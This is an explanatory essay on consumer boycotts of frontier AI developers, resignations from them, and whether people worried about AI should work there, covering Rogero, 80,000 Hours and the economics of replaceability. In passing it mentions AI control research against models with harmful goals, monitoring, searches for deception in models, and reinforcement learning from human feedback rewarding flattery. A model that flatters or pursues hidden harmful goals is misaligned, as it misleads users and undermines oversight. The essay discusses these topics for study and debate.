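# Boycotts of AI developers and refusals to work with them: the arguments and the evidence

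## What counts as a boycott of an AI developer or a refusal to work with one?

A boycott is an organised refusal to deal with a person, company or country, as a protest. The word comes from Charles Boycott, a landlord's agent whose neighbours shunned him in 1880 at the urging of the Irish Land League, a tenants' movement. People now boycott frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general AI models. Those who withdraw include customers, as well as employees, job candidates, academics and artists who withhold their work.

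### The forms of refusal

A consumer boycott is an organised refusal to buy or use a company's products in order to change its conduct or express condemnation. The best-known example in AI is QuitGPT, which *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes as a youth-led campaign against OpenAI. A firm that cancels an AI product because it costs too much is not boycotting the developer, even though the developer loses the same revenue. Many businesses are cutting back on AI for this reason. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), 40% put their savings from AI below 10%. President Trump's instruction to US federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models was closer to a government sanction than to a boycott.

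The opposite of a boycott is a "buycott", in which people buy from a company to reward it. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Someone who cancels ChatGPT and pays for Anthropic's Claude because of that refusal is boycotting OpenAI and buycotting Anthropic.

Refusal to work with an AI developer means declining, on moral grounds, to join it, stay with it, contract for it or collaborate with it. In the simplest case, a machine learning graduate turns down an offer from OpenAI because she thinks its products are dangerous. In a public resignation, an employee leaves and openly states their objections, as Jacob Coxon did on leaving Anthropic in September 2026. Task refusal means openly declining particular work while staying employed. For example, an engineer at Google might tell her manager that she will not write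 code for a weapons contract.

Workers can also act together by striking or threatening to leave as a group. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. That protest was not about AI, but Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) counts it as a precedent for AI workers and credits it with helping to end forced arbitration for Google's full-time staff.

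People who don't work for an AI developer can refuse to collaborate with it or to let it use their work. In April 2018 about 50 signatories pledged to stop all joint work with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Belfield recounts that KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. Artists and writers can refuse to license their work, or take it offline so that AI companies cannot train on it. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) calls taking work offline a "data strike" and gives the example of fan fiction writers who removed their public stories.

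The same study describes "data poisoning", in which people plant misleading material for AI companies to scrape, but this is sabotage and falls outside open refusal. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between "resistance", in which people try to get around a system, and "contestation", in which they make explicit demands of identifiable people or institutions. Contestation is a little too narrow a category for this report, because the graduate who turns down OpenAI has refused to work with it even if she demands nothing from anyone.

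### Exit and voice

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when they think an organisation is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by speaking up, which he called voice. Exit gives managers less information than voice does. A manager can learn from a falling subscriber count that something is wrong, but not what the problem is.

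Hirschman thought that easy exit tends to weaken voice. One of his examples was a declining public school. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools first, so the school loses the people who would have pressed it to improve. Similarly, if the most safety-minded researchers leave an AI company, the ones who remain may be less inclined to object. Hirschman later acknowledged that exit can also strengthen voice, as in East Germany in 1989, when mass emigration led people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets for change.

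Most of the refusals described above combine exit and voice. A public resignation is exit accompanied by voice, while refusing a task is mostly voice. A threat to leave is voice backed by the possibility of exit, and its force depends on bargaining power, which Belfield takes to be the ability to harm the other side's interests while withstanding harm to one's own. Belfield thought AI researchers had a lot of bargaining power. He also noted that technology companies widely used non-disclosure agreements, which limit what people can say even after they leave. In a small British survey that he cites, 16% of people in AI had left a company over a product they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall. Presumably most of them left without protest, and their managers may never have learned why.

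### What a refusal is for

*Sweatshop Boycotts*, an article on the ethics of boycotting, summarises the four motives for a boycott that the philosopher Linda Radzik distinguishes: avoiding complicity, condemning something, punishing the target, and coercing it into changing. Punishment and coercion both work by taking away something the company wants, so for AI developers it is simpler to speak of three purposes, each of which needs its own kind of evidence: depriving the company of money or talent, sending a signal to the public and government, and avoiding complicity in a wrong.

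Deprivation requires the most evidence because it rests on a causal claim. One has to know how much revenue or how many staff the company lost, how much of that it would have lost anyway, and whether the loss changed what it did. The second point is easy to overlook. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimates that 41% of OpenAI's subscribers leave within a year, so a campaign that counts every cancellation as protest will include many customers who would have left anyway.

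The usual sign of success is a concession, meaning a change in conduct that wholly or partly meets a demand. But a concession can have other causes, and the company can reverse it. Pi and colleagues studied 43 cases in which people made demands over AI systems and found that success was often partial, reversible or limited in scope. They chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so their collection cannot show how often pressure works. I would guess that it makes the average campaign look more successful than it is.

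A signal's effect depends less on how many people send it than on who sends it and whether the audience understands it. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote publicly that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within a decade. The post drew more than 20 million views, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, cited it when calling for a public boycott in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026). Hubinger had not quit, so people can send at least some signals of this kind without resigning. The number of views doesn't show that the post affected policy. Better evidence would be that voters or officials learned something from it and acted differently. Companies do pay attention to public feeling. Anthropic planned to tell potential investors that public hostility to AI was a key risk, according to Gizmodo's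 *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*, but this doesn't show how much of that hostility comes from boycotts.

Data on outcomes matter little to someone whose aim is to avoid taking part in a wrong. If helping a company is wrong, the refusal succeeds as soon as the person stops helping, even if nobody at the company notices. The case for refusing depends on a moral argument and on evidence that the company does the thing in question and that the person's money or work contributes to it. That contribution is less obvious for people who use a product for free. PitchBook estimates that OpenAI spends about $2.9 billion serving 910 million people who pay nothing, or roughly $3 each. If these users are complicit, they must contribute something other than payment, such as data or the user numbers that OpenAI can show to investors.

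An action can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. A researcher who leaves without explanation avoids taking part in work she objects to, but sends no signal. A campaigner who promises to hurt a company's revenue, fails, and then says the point was always conscience has switched to a different argument, which may be a good one but needs its own defence.

### The main grievances

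The companies concede more about the risk of catastrophe than about any other grievance. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its stock market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Marcus thinks extinction is unlikely but shares the grievance because he worries about AI-generated pathogens, wars that AI disinformation starts or escalates, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He wants a pause on building, or at least deploying, AI that people cannot trust, and he would lift it if the companies got "their house in order".

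A second group of objections concerns military and surveillance use. These objections led Google employees to campaign against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract. They also led Google and Amazon workers to write an anonymous letter pressing their employers to cancel a contract with Israel, as *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) describes.

Company politics is another reason for boycotts. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump, and $25 million to Leading the Future, which campaigns against AI regulation, according to the trade site Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). The boycott campaign Resist and Unsubscribe calls "Chat GPT" Trump's biggest tech donor, which blurs the difference between the company and one of its executives. The campaign also accuses OpenAI of helping ICE,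 the US immigration enforcement agency.

Complaints about harm to workers and creators vary the most. Artists object that developers scraped their work without consent and that employers now use the resulting models to replace them. Hollywood film workers struck in 2023 partly over AI. In Kenya, data annotators whom a subcontractor hired to work on ChatGPT alleged that they were paid less than $2 an hour to review violent text and images, and that the work caused them lasting psychological harm.

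The grievance largely determines which developers it makes sense to boycott or refuse to work with. A customer angry about Brockman's donations can switch to Claude and be satisfied. A customer who thinks that all frontier development risks catastrophe has reason to switch only if Anthropic is meaningfully safer than OpenAI, and many people who hold that view doubt it.

### What the companies need

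Frontier AI companies need huge sums of money, mostly to pay for computing power. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its bills are fixed but its customers can leave at any time, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, singled out as a danger to its margins. OpenAI is in a similar position. PitchBook expects its computing commitments to rise from $15 billion in 2026 to $80 billion in 2028, more than its projected revenue for that year.

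This makes the companies sensitive to losing revenue, but only part of that revenue comes from individual consumers. If a million people each stopped paying $20 a month, a company of Anthropic's size would lose $60 million a quarter, or less than 0.4% of its third-quarter revenue. Belfield argued in 2020 that Google was more exposed to public sentiment than Palantir, a data analysis firm that relies on a few large clients. By that reasoning, ordinary consumers can hurt Anthropic, whose biggest customers are companies, less than they can hurt OpenAI. Investors can also cover a shortfall for some time. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, and OpenAI has said that Microsoft provides "a substantial portion" of its financing and computing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*.

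AI developers also need skilled researchers, and here a small number of people can matter much more. "There aren't enough researchers to go around," Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019, advising researchers to "vote with their feet". Belfield based much of his case on that scarcity, but he left open whether the supply of talent would catch up with demand and whether AI workers would stay united. He was thinking mostly of new graduates as the source of supply. By late 2026, some of it comes from AI models. Anthropic says in its prospectus, as quoted by Nolan, that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research. If that continues, threatening to withhold labour will probably become less effective, at least for people whose work the models can do.

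It also matters what kind of research a person does. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, for instance by finding training methods that get more out of the same computing power. Safety research tries to make them less dangerous, which includes alignment (trying to make AI systems do what people intend), monitoring models, and testing them for dangerous abilities. The two can overlap. For example, training chatbots on human ratings of their answers grew partly out of alignment research, and it also made the chatbots much easier to sell.

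The main reason to treat resignations by capabilities and safety researchers differently is that losing a capabilities researcher may slow a company down a little, while losing a safety researcher may make it less careful without slowing it down. But safety staff also help a company recruit and win trust. According to the website The State of AI, Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, so a safety team can draw talented people to a company even when they think its overall course is dangerous.

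## Should someone worried about AI take a job at a frontier AI company?

Like Coxon, many people who fear advanced AI have gone to work at a frontier AI company, often hoping to make the technology less dangerous from inside. In June 2025 Joe Rogero, who writes about AI risk, argued that this is almost always wrong. Promising software engineers had been asking him whether to work at a frontier AI company, and he always said no. His argument goes like this:

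1. The main output of frontier AI companies is research that makes AI more capable and brings superhuman AI closer.
2. None of the companies is on track to solve alignment before that happens.
3. Most safety work at these companies either feeds into their products or gives them an excuse to keep building, and it leaves the hard problems unsolved.
4. Pressure inside the companies changes what the people who join them think, do and say.
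5. So taking a job there, even a safety job, is by default a grave mistake.

Rogero expects that signing up to help with capabilities research is "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make", and he thinks most people who join to do safety research end up helping with it. His conclusion can't rest only on what the companies produce and whether they can solve alignment, because a person can do good work in a harmful organisation, as a doctor can in a badly run prison. It also depends on whether he is right about what happens to safety research and to the people who do it.

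80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good with their careers, takes a more mixed view in its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). It surveyed experts three times and last revised the guide substantially in August 2024. The guide's recommendation is "it's complicated". Some jobs at these companies may be among the best ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and others may be extremely harmful.

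### What the companies mostly produce

Rogero and his critics mostly agree that these companies put far more effort into making AI powerful than into making it safe. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside spending on capabilities. Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four companies, 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. Around 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

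Some of the other 97% work in areas such as sales rather than building more powerful models. The research group Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. But sales revenue pays for research, and 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies, including those in marketing and fundraising, speed up progress towards dangerous systems.

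Faster AI progress leaves less time to make AI safe. The 80,000 Hours guide accepts this as a rule of thumb, but adds that the world's supply of computing power grows whether or not researchers slow down, so a delay now could lead to a more sudden jump later, when there is more hardware to run new methods on. The guide also ranks technical work by how much it speeds up progress, treating building larger models as the most worrying and work after the initial training, such as fine-tuning, as milder. That ranking looks dated, because since late 2024 the companies have got much of their progress from reinforcement learning after the initial training. An engineer who takes a "post-training" job in 2026 may well be working on the frontier of capabilities.

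### Whether anyone is on track to solve alignment

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees with Rogero that nobody has an adequate plan, but he took a job at Anthropic anyway. He explained the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* in November 2025, after nearly seven years at a foundation that funds AI safety work. He thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in destroying it. The most promising plan he knows of amounts to getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem. He says that a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

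Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought he could do useful work there, helping to write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He also thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be, and he says his decision doesn't depend on it. One reader commented that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". That is unfair, because his position is consistent. If the companies are going to build dangerous systems whatever he does, their lack of a good plan can be a reason to go and help them.

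Rogero replies that the help won't be enough. Anthropic has to keep up with its rivals to attract investment, so he thinks it couldn't heed its alignment researchers for long if they advised against training the next model. Some of his critics think he is far too pessimistic about the technical problem. They point out that current language models follow instructions and understand human wishes better than most people expected ten years ago. His defenders answer that users can still trick these models into misbehaving, and that methods that work on today's models may fail on much smarter ones.

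The argument depends heavily on these beliefs about how hard alignment is, as an exchange between two of Rogero's readers shows. One supposed that the companies have a 20% chance of solving alignment and said that a single hire who raised it to 20.01% would have achieved something incredible. The other supposed that nonprofit researchers, given enough time, would have an 80% chance of solving it themselves. If success by either group is enough and their chances are independent, the hire's 0.01 percentage points matter only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, so they raise the overall chance of success by 0.002 points. But the hire may also speed the company up and leave the nonprofits less time. Any fall in the nonprofits' chance matters in the 80% of cases where the companies fail, so a fall of just 0.0025 points would cancel the gain.

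If the nonprofits' chance is 10% instead of 80%, the same hire is worth 0.009 points, and the job does net harm only if it lowers the nonprofits' chance by more than 0.011 points, four and a half times as much as in the 80% case. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, but they suggest that someone can take extinction seriously and still reject Rogero's conclusion, if they doubt that outsiders would solve alignment given more time, or doubt that one safety researcher speeds a company up much. One of his critics seems right to complain that he presents as common sense an argument whose assumptions many people worried about extinction don't share.

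Some evidence from inside the industry supports his view. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026), researchers say that the leading companies are racing to build more capable systems while safety falls behind. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that even the chief executives of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. This suggests that the companies are short of time, but it doesn't settle whether a safety researcher should help them or stay away.

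### Where safety research ends up

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on human ratings, is the standard example of safety research that improved a product. Researchers wanted a way to teach AI goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful. In this method, people pick the answer they prefer from several that a model gives to the same request. Researchers use those choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people will like. They then train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

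This method makes a model much more likely to do what its user wants and to refuse dangerous requests. It also helped turn programs that only continued a piece of text into assistants that people would pay for. 80,000 Hours says that the method has helped people control models but has arguably also sped up the whole field. It guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that experts disagree about which research does. Another weakness of the method is that it rewards answers people like, and people often like flattery.

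Rogero thinks other safety research can also help make AI more capable. A company can train its models to do better on a test that researchers designed to detect dangerous abilities. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could help engineers make models more efficient. And some alignment plans rely on AI systems that are as good as human researchers at checking other AI systems, so someone has to build those systems first.

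Safety research may do more good than harm even if it also helps the company sell its products. An honest model, for example, is both safer and a better product than a deceptive one. In a debate over the career guide, one participant argued that people should ask how much a project advances safety relative to capabilities, since safety work that never makes a model more useful probably achieves nothing. That is a better test than whether the company profits, but it is hard to apply before the research is done.

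Rogero also argues that safety work gives the companies an excuse to continue. A reputation for safety helps them recruit, as it did with Coxon, and Fortune (2024) drew a similar lesson when the alignment researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by a researcher who was about to join a company's safety team, lists among the risks "safetywashing", in which a company uses someone's research for publicity while doing little for safety. The researcher may find this hard to notice and even harder to stop.

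But to show that this makes safety research harmful overall, Rogero would need evidence that, without the research, companies would have slowed down or governments would have regulated them more strictly. He gives no example. Safety research may have prevented one or the other, but xAI has competed at the frontier with almost no safety staff, which suggests that a company doesn't need safety research as an excuse.

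### Access and skills

People who do safety research inside a company can use its unreleased models, its computing power and its engineers' knowledge. Their work is also easier for the company to adopt. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* explains that an outsider has to hope someone at the company will read a paper, think it good enough to act on, and put it into practice. Inside the company, a manager has the job of pushing for the research to be used. This advantage matters more if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

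Rogero credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with some landmark safety research and says he is glad it exists. But he thinks it is too little and too late, and he warns that a strict contract may stop researchers from taking their insights elsewhere. He also writes that most of the promising approaches to safety began outside the companies. One is AI control, which tries to prevent a model from doing harm even if it has harmful goals. The nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered it.

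Buck Shlegeris, who works at Redwood, thinks someone still has to put such ideas into practice. His *Ten people on the inside* (2025) describes an imagined careless company where only ten employees worry about AI turning against people. They might get 3% of the company's computing power, and they could only introduce measures that don't slow anyone else down. Shlegeris thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially. Several commenters were more sceptical. One said the group would probably get 0.3% of the computing power and that almost every useful measure would make someone's work harder, though he thought monitoring a company's own use of its models might come close to being an exception.

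Shlegeris adds that one more safety researcher makes much less difference at Anthropic, which already employs many. 80,000 Hours recommends working at companies that acknowledge the risks and have teams working on them. Both can be right, since a safety researcher at a careless company has more to fix but less support. For a typical recruit, support probably matters more, because few people have the political skill to change much in a hostile workplace.

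Rogero is less convincing about skills. He argues that anyone good enough to get a research job at a frontier company can already do good research elsewhere, and that the companies are chaotic and offer little mentorship. But people also take these jobs for contacts, credentials and first-hand knowledge of how the companies make decisions. 80,000 Hours rates such jobs among the best preparation for a career in AI safety. Its *What should you do next?* gives the example of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Her case supports working at a frontier company for a while, provided one is willing to leave.

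### Influence and whistleblowing

Some people hope to change a company's decisions from inside. Rogero says they would have to reach a position of influence, avoid being won over, push the company against its financial interests, and survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. He thinks "this game was already played, and the incentives won". He has in mind OpenAI, where several senior safety staff left in 2024. The company had publicly promised their team 20% of its computing power and reportedly didn't deliver it.

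More recent evidence gives slightly more support to the idea that employees can influence their companies. 80,000 Hours says that OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities got "meaningful clarifications and commitments" from it. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt within their companies. But a commitment about political activities is much easier to win than a slower pace of research, and Rogero's main claim is that nobody who joins now will be able to slow the companies down. 80,000 Hours also calls the chance to shape a company's culture a bonus that probably shouldn't be a big reason for taking a job.

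A company can also influence others by example. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. But Carlsmith notes that critics accuse Anthropic of weakening its policy since then, and he takes this as a sign of how little such voluntary rules can guarantee. In December 2026, former Anthropic researcher Shaya Zarkesh told former colleagues that the company's example may have little effect on rivals that don't trust or cooperate with it (EconoTimes, *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*).

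Others want worried people inside the companies to raise the alarm, because outsiders may not know when the danger becomes acute as companies keep more of their models to themselves. Rogero is sympathetic but has three doubts. Companies will probably reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, so a new recruit won't see it, and some senior people already say in private that they would speak out. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, because the company can move them away from sensitive work even if the law prevents it from firing them. And there may be no single piece of evidence that convinces the public, so an insider who waits for one may wait too long.

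The point about seniority is strong for people at the start of their careers. The point about evidence has looked weaker since September 2026, when public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic over the danger of extinction. Much of that attention came because he had worked there. People will apparently sometimes listen to an insider's judgement without secret documents to back it up, though they may listen less as more insiders speak.

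Working at a company can also make it harder to speak freely about it. Until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before joining Anthropic. He needs approval to write about his work there but can otherwise publish what he likes, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A junior applicant probably couldn't get the same terms.

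### How a workplace changes beliefs

Rogero warns recruits that they "will be assimilated". This could happen partly because people tend to drift towards the views of those they talk to every day, and *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* suggests that the typical employee of a frontier company is less afraid of future systems than a worried newcomer is. Employees often own shares that rise in value if the company succeeds, and some receive them gradually, which rewards them for staying. Managers also tend to believe in the company's decisions, or they would have left.

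All of this is plausible, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Rogero cites Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who noticed the effect himself. On the other side, Hubinger publicly warned about extinction while working at Anthropic, and the researchers leading the revolt that Curi describes have kept some independence. We can't tell from these cases how common the effect is, because people who speak out get more news coverage than people who slowly stop worrying. It would help to ask recruits to estimate the risk before they start and again two years later.

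Someone who joins a company may change their mind for a good reason, such as learning that a danger is smaller than it looked from outside. Carlsmith refuses to promise that his views won't move towards those of his colleagues, because his colleagues may turn out to be right. But he published his views at length before he joined, so other people can at least see whether they change.

80,000 Hours advises people who take these jobs to keep friends outside the company, save enough money to quit, and notice if their role changes. It has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles. One reader of its guide suggested also giving away the difference between the company's salary and what a safety job elsewhere would pay. That would make it harder for people who are there for the money to tell themselves they are there for the good of the world.

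### Which jobs are easier to defend

Information security is the easiest role to defend. Security staff stop criminals and foreign governments from stealing a company's models, and only people inside the company can do most of that work. 80,000 Hours guesses that the work is useful regardless of how responsible the company is. Almost anyone, including people who wish the developer had never built the model, would think it worse for a thief to have it if the thief would use it more recklessly than the developer.

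The value of safety jobs varies more, because companies decide what to call "safety". A team that looks for deception in models before release may prevent serious harm, while an "alignment" team may mostly make a chatbot more pleasant. Applicants can judge a team by asking what it has published or changed, who can overrule it, and how much computing power it gets.

Policy jobs at AI companies vary widely. One at OpenAI involves writing rules about AI and cyberattacks, and the *Opportunities Board*, a listing site for the effective altruism movement, labels it as having "direct high impact". Other policy staff deal with governments. 80,000 Hours thinks these staff have often done useful work, for example on a US executive order on AI safety, but notes that they are helping companies shape the rules for themselves and their competitors. Someone who thinks AI needs much stricter regulation should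 be especially wary of a job that might involve lobbying against it.

For capabilities jobs, the guide's advice is close to Rogero's. 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding them, along with jobs in sales, communications and fundraising, unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about its effect on the world. The advice was less strict in June 2023, when 80,000 Hours said that many jobs advancing capabilities, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and could even be beneficial. So 80,000 Hours and Rogero now disagree mainly about safety, security and policy jobs, which are a small share of the total. Rogero's default seems too strong for security work and for safety teams with real authority, but about right for a safety job whose purpose the company can't clearly explain.

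### Should career advisers advertise these jobs?

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, and critics have objected to its listings for years. In 2023 one complained that it advertised jobs in IT support, software engineering and product management at OpenAI and Anthropic as "handpicked" ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. The board's staff removed one job and defended the rest. After the departures from OpenAI in 2024, another critic asked them to stop listing OpenAI jobs. He accepted that a few people might do good there, but thought they would need unusual skill and judgement and that a public job board can't select for these. A commenter added that anyone who needs a job board to find out about OpenAI is unlikely to make it safer.

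The board's manager replied that he had also lost confidence in OpenAI, but that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. He limited the company's listings to security and direct safety work and attached a link to the career guide. Critics said many readers would take a listing as an endorsement despite any disclaimer. They also asked how the board would know if OpenAI mislabeled other work as "alignment". The manager said he relied on the teams' descriptions of their work and would change his mind if their published research didn't match. This is a weak check because OpenAI publishes only some of its research. In a later exchange, he said the board would never list a job it thought harmful in the hope that a better person would do less damage in it.

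80,000 Hours still advertises these jobs. In November 2026 its job board listed 39 open roles at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI, which 80,000 Hours described as "AI safety, policy & security roles only". Anthropic had more listings than three independent safety organisations combined (Redwood Research, Apollo Research and FAR AI). According to 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), it stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change in July because AI had become an "all-hands-on-deck situation".

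The guide's official answer is still "it's complicated", and it warns that applicants must be willing to leave if they conclude that the work is harmful. It also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, whose article it recommends, co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This conflict of interest is a good reason for applicants to also talk to someone like Rogero before they accept an offer, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

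## Does refusing matter if someone else will take the job?

An engineer who turns down a capabilities job at OpenAI may suspect that she has achieved nothing, because the company will hire the next person on its list. The same thought can persuade people to accept jobs they think are harmful. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 paper, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003) gives the example of a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer too, and few people would accept the excuse from a killer. But he thinks the argument is hard to answer for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences.

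The argument rests on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if one person refused. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applies it to careers in general. He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she had turned the job down, a slightly less efficient person would have taken it and saved nine, so Sophie's taking the job saves only one more life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful jobs. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she probably causes no more carbon emissions than whoever would have had her job, and she may cause fewer if she cares about the climate. She can also give away much of her salary, so some people gain and nobody loses. By this reasoning, a worried engineer could take the OpenAI job, donate half her pay to AI safety groups,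 and do more good than if she had refused.

### Why replacement is rarely complete

MacAskill says in a footnote that replacement can be "considerably more complex" than in his example. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) is partly an apology for having ignored this. In its early days, the organisation sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is close to zero, and used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful work. The article says replaceability makes someone's impact smaller than it looks, but doesn't show how much smaller. Someone in a very harmful job would still do a lot of harm even if replaceability halved their impact.

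A company that loses its first choice may find nobody suitable at the same salary and leave the job empty. If it hires its second choice, that person will probably do the work less well. Hiring a replacement can also leave a vacancy elsewhere, so one refusal can set off a chain of replacements, which Todd's thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) calls the "Iteration Effect". Suppose OpenAI fills the job with someone from Google DeepMind, and DeepMind can't find anyone to take over that person's work. OpenAI has lost almost nothing, but the frontier companies together are one researcher short. If DeepMind hires a university researcher, the university loses a researcher instead.

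Glover himself answers the weapons scientist by pointing to side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. His refusal may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues who know him. If he takes the job, the applicants he beat will probably only complain about the job market. Glover thinks people underrate side effects that reinforce themselves, which he calls spirals. In a run on a currency, for example, each person who stops buying it makes others less willing to buy. Refusals to work for an AI company could spread the same way, but only if other people hear about them.

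Glover admits that side effects won't always give someone a good reason to refuse. They may give none to an obscure scientist with a large family to support, little influence and no other job offers. But the scientist should still avoid what *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on Glover's paper, calls a "size illusion". Giving to famine relief, for example, may save someone's life even if it won't end the famine. Similarly, an engineer who can't stop the race to build AI may still be able to slow one dangerous project.

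### What supply and demand predict

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses a standard economic method to estimate how many extra jobs are created when one more person offers to work in a field. The answer is between zero and one. By the same reasoning, when one person withdraws, the field loses between zero and one job.

Suppose that many companies hire from a large pool of similar workers, and pay adjusts until the number of people willing to work matches the number the companies want. If one person withdraws, the companies are one worker short at the old rate of pay, so they offer more. Higher pay attracts some new workers but also leads companies to cut some jobs. Pay stops rising once the workers gained and the jobs cut add up to one.

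Let s be the elasticity of labour supply, meaning the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when pay goes up by 1%. Let d be the size of the elasticity of labour demand, the percentage by which the number of jobs on offer falls when pay goes up by 1%. If there are N workers and pay rises by x%, then s × x × N/100 people join and d × x × N/100 jobs disappear. The two must add up to one, so the share of the gap that comes from lost jobs, f, is:

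f = d/(s + d)

If supply and demand for labor are equally elastic, each person who withdraws reduces employment by half a job on average. The reduction is a third of a job if supply is twice as elastic as demand, and a tenth if it is nine times as elastic. A company may not react at all when one candidate says no, but if companies would cut 300 jobs after 1,000 people withdrew, each withdrawal cuts 0.3 jobs on average. Commenting on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Todd put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8 jobs.

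The value of f varies a lot between fields. Banking skills are useful in other industries, so people move in and out easily, and 80,000 Hours expects f to be below 0.5. It expects a higher figure in charity work, where people care more about the job itself and are slower to join or leave when pay changes. If something other than pay limits the number of jobs, as with training places for British barristers, f is close to zero. The model doesn't fit very specialised jobs, where an employer hires everyone good enough and still wants more. In those jobs, each refusal probably leaves the employer almost one worker short.

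Nobody seems to have estimated f for AI researchers. The formula applies only to people who leave the whole market. An engineer who rejects OpenAI and joins Anthropic doesn't reduce the number of people building frontier AI.

### How much harm a refusal averts

The number of lost jobs isn't enough, because a replacement may do more or less harm than the person who refused. Let h be the net harm the person would do in the job, after subtracting any good, and let r be the harm a replacement would do. The company fills the job with probability 1 − f, so on average:

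Harm averted = h − (1 − f) × r

Suppose the person would do 10 units of harm and the replacement 12. If f is 1/3, the replacement does 8 units on average, so refusing prevents 2. If f is 0.1, the replacement does 10.8 units on average, so refusing adds 0.8. In this example, refusing reduces harm only if f is above 1/6.

The company's second choice is usually less productive, which makes them less harmful in a job that speeds up dangerous research, but they may also care less about safety, which could make them more harmful. As in the example, someone who gets 80% as much done but does 50% more harm per unit of work does 1.2 times as much harm overall. Such an increase is more plausible for a manager who decides when an AI model is ready for release than for an engineer who makes training run faster, because the engineer's code has much the same effect whatever she believes about extinction.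 If the replacement would do no more harm than the person who refuses, refusing can't increase the harm in this model, however small f is.

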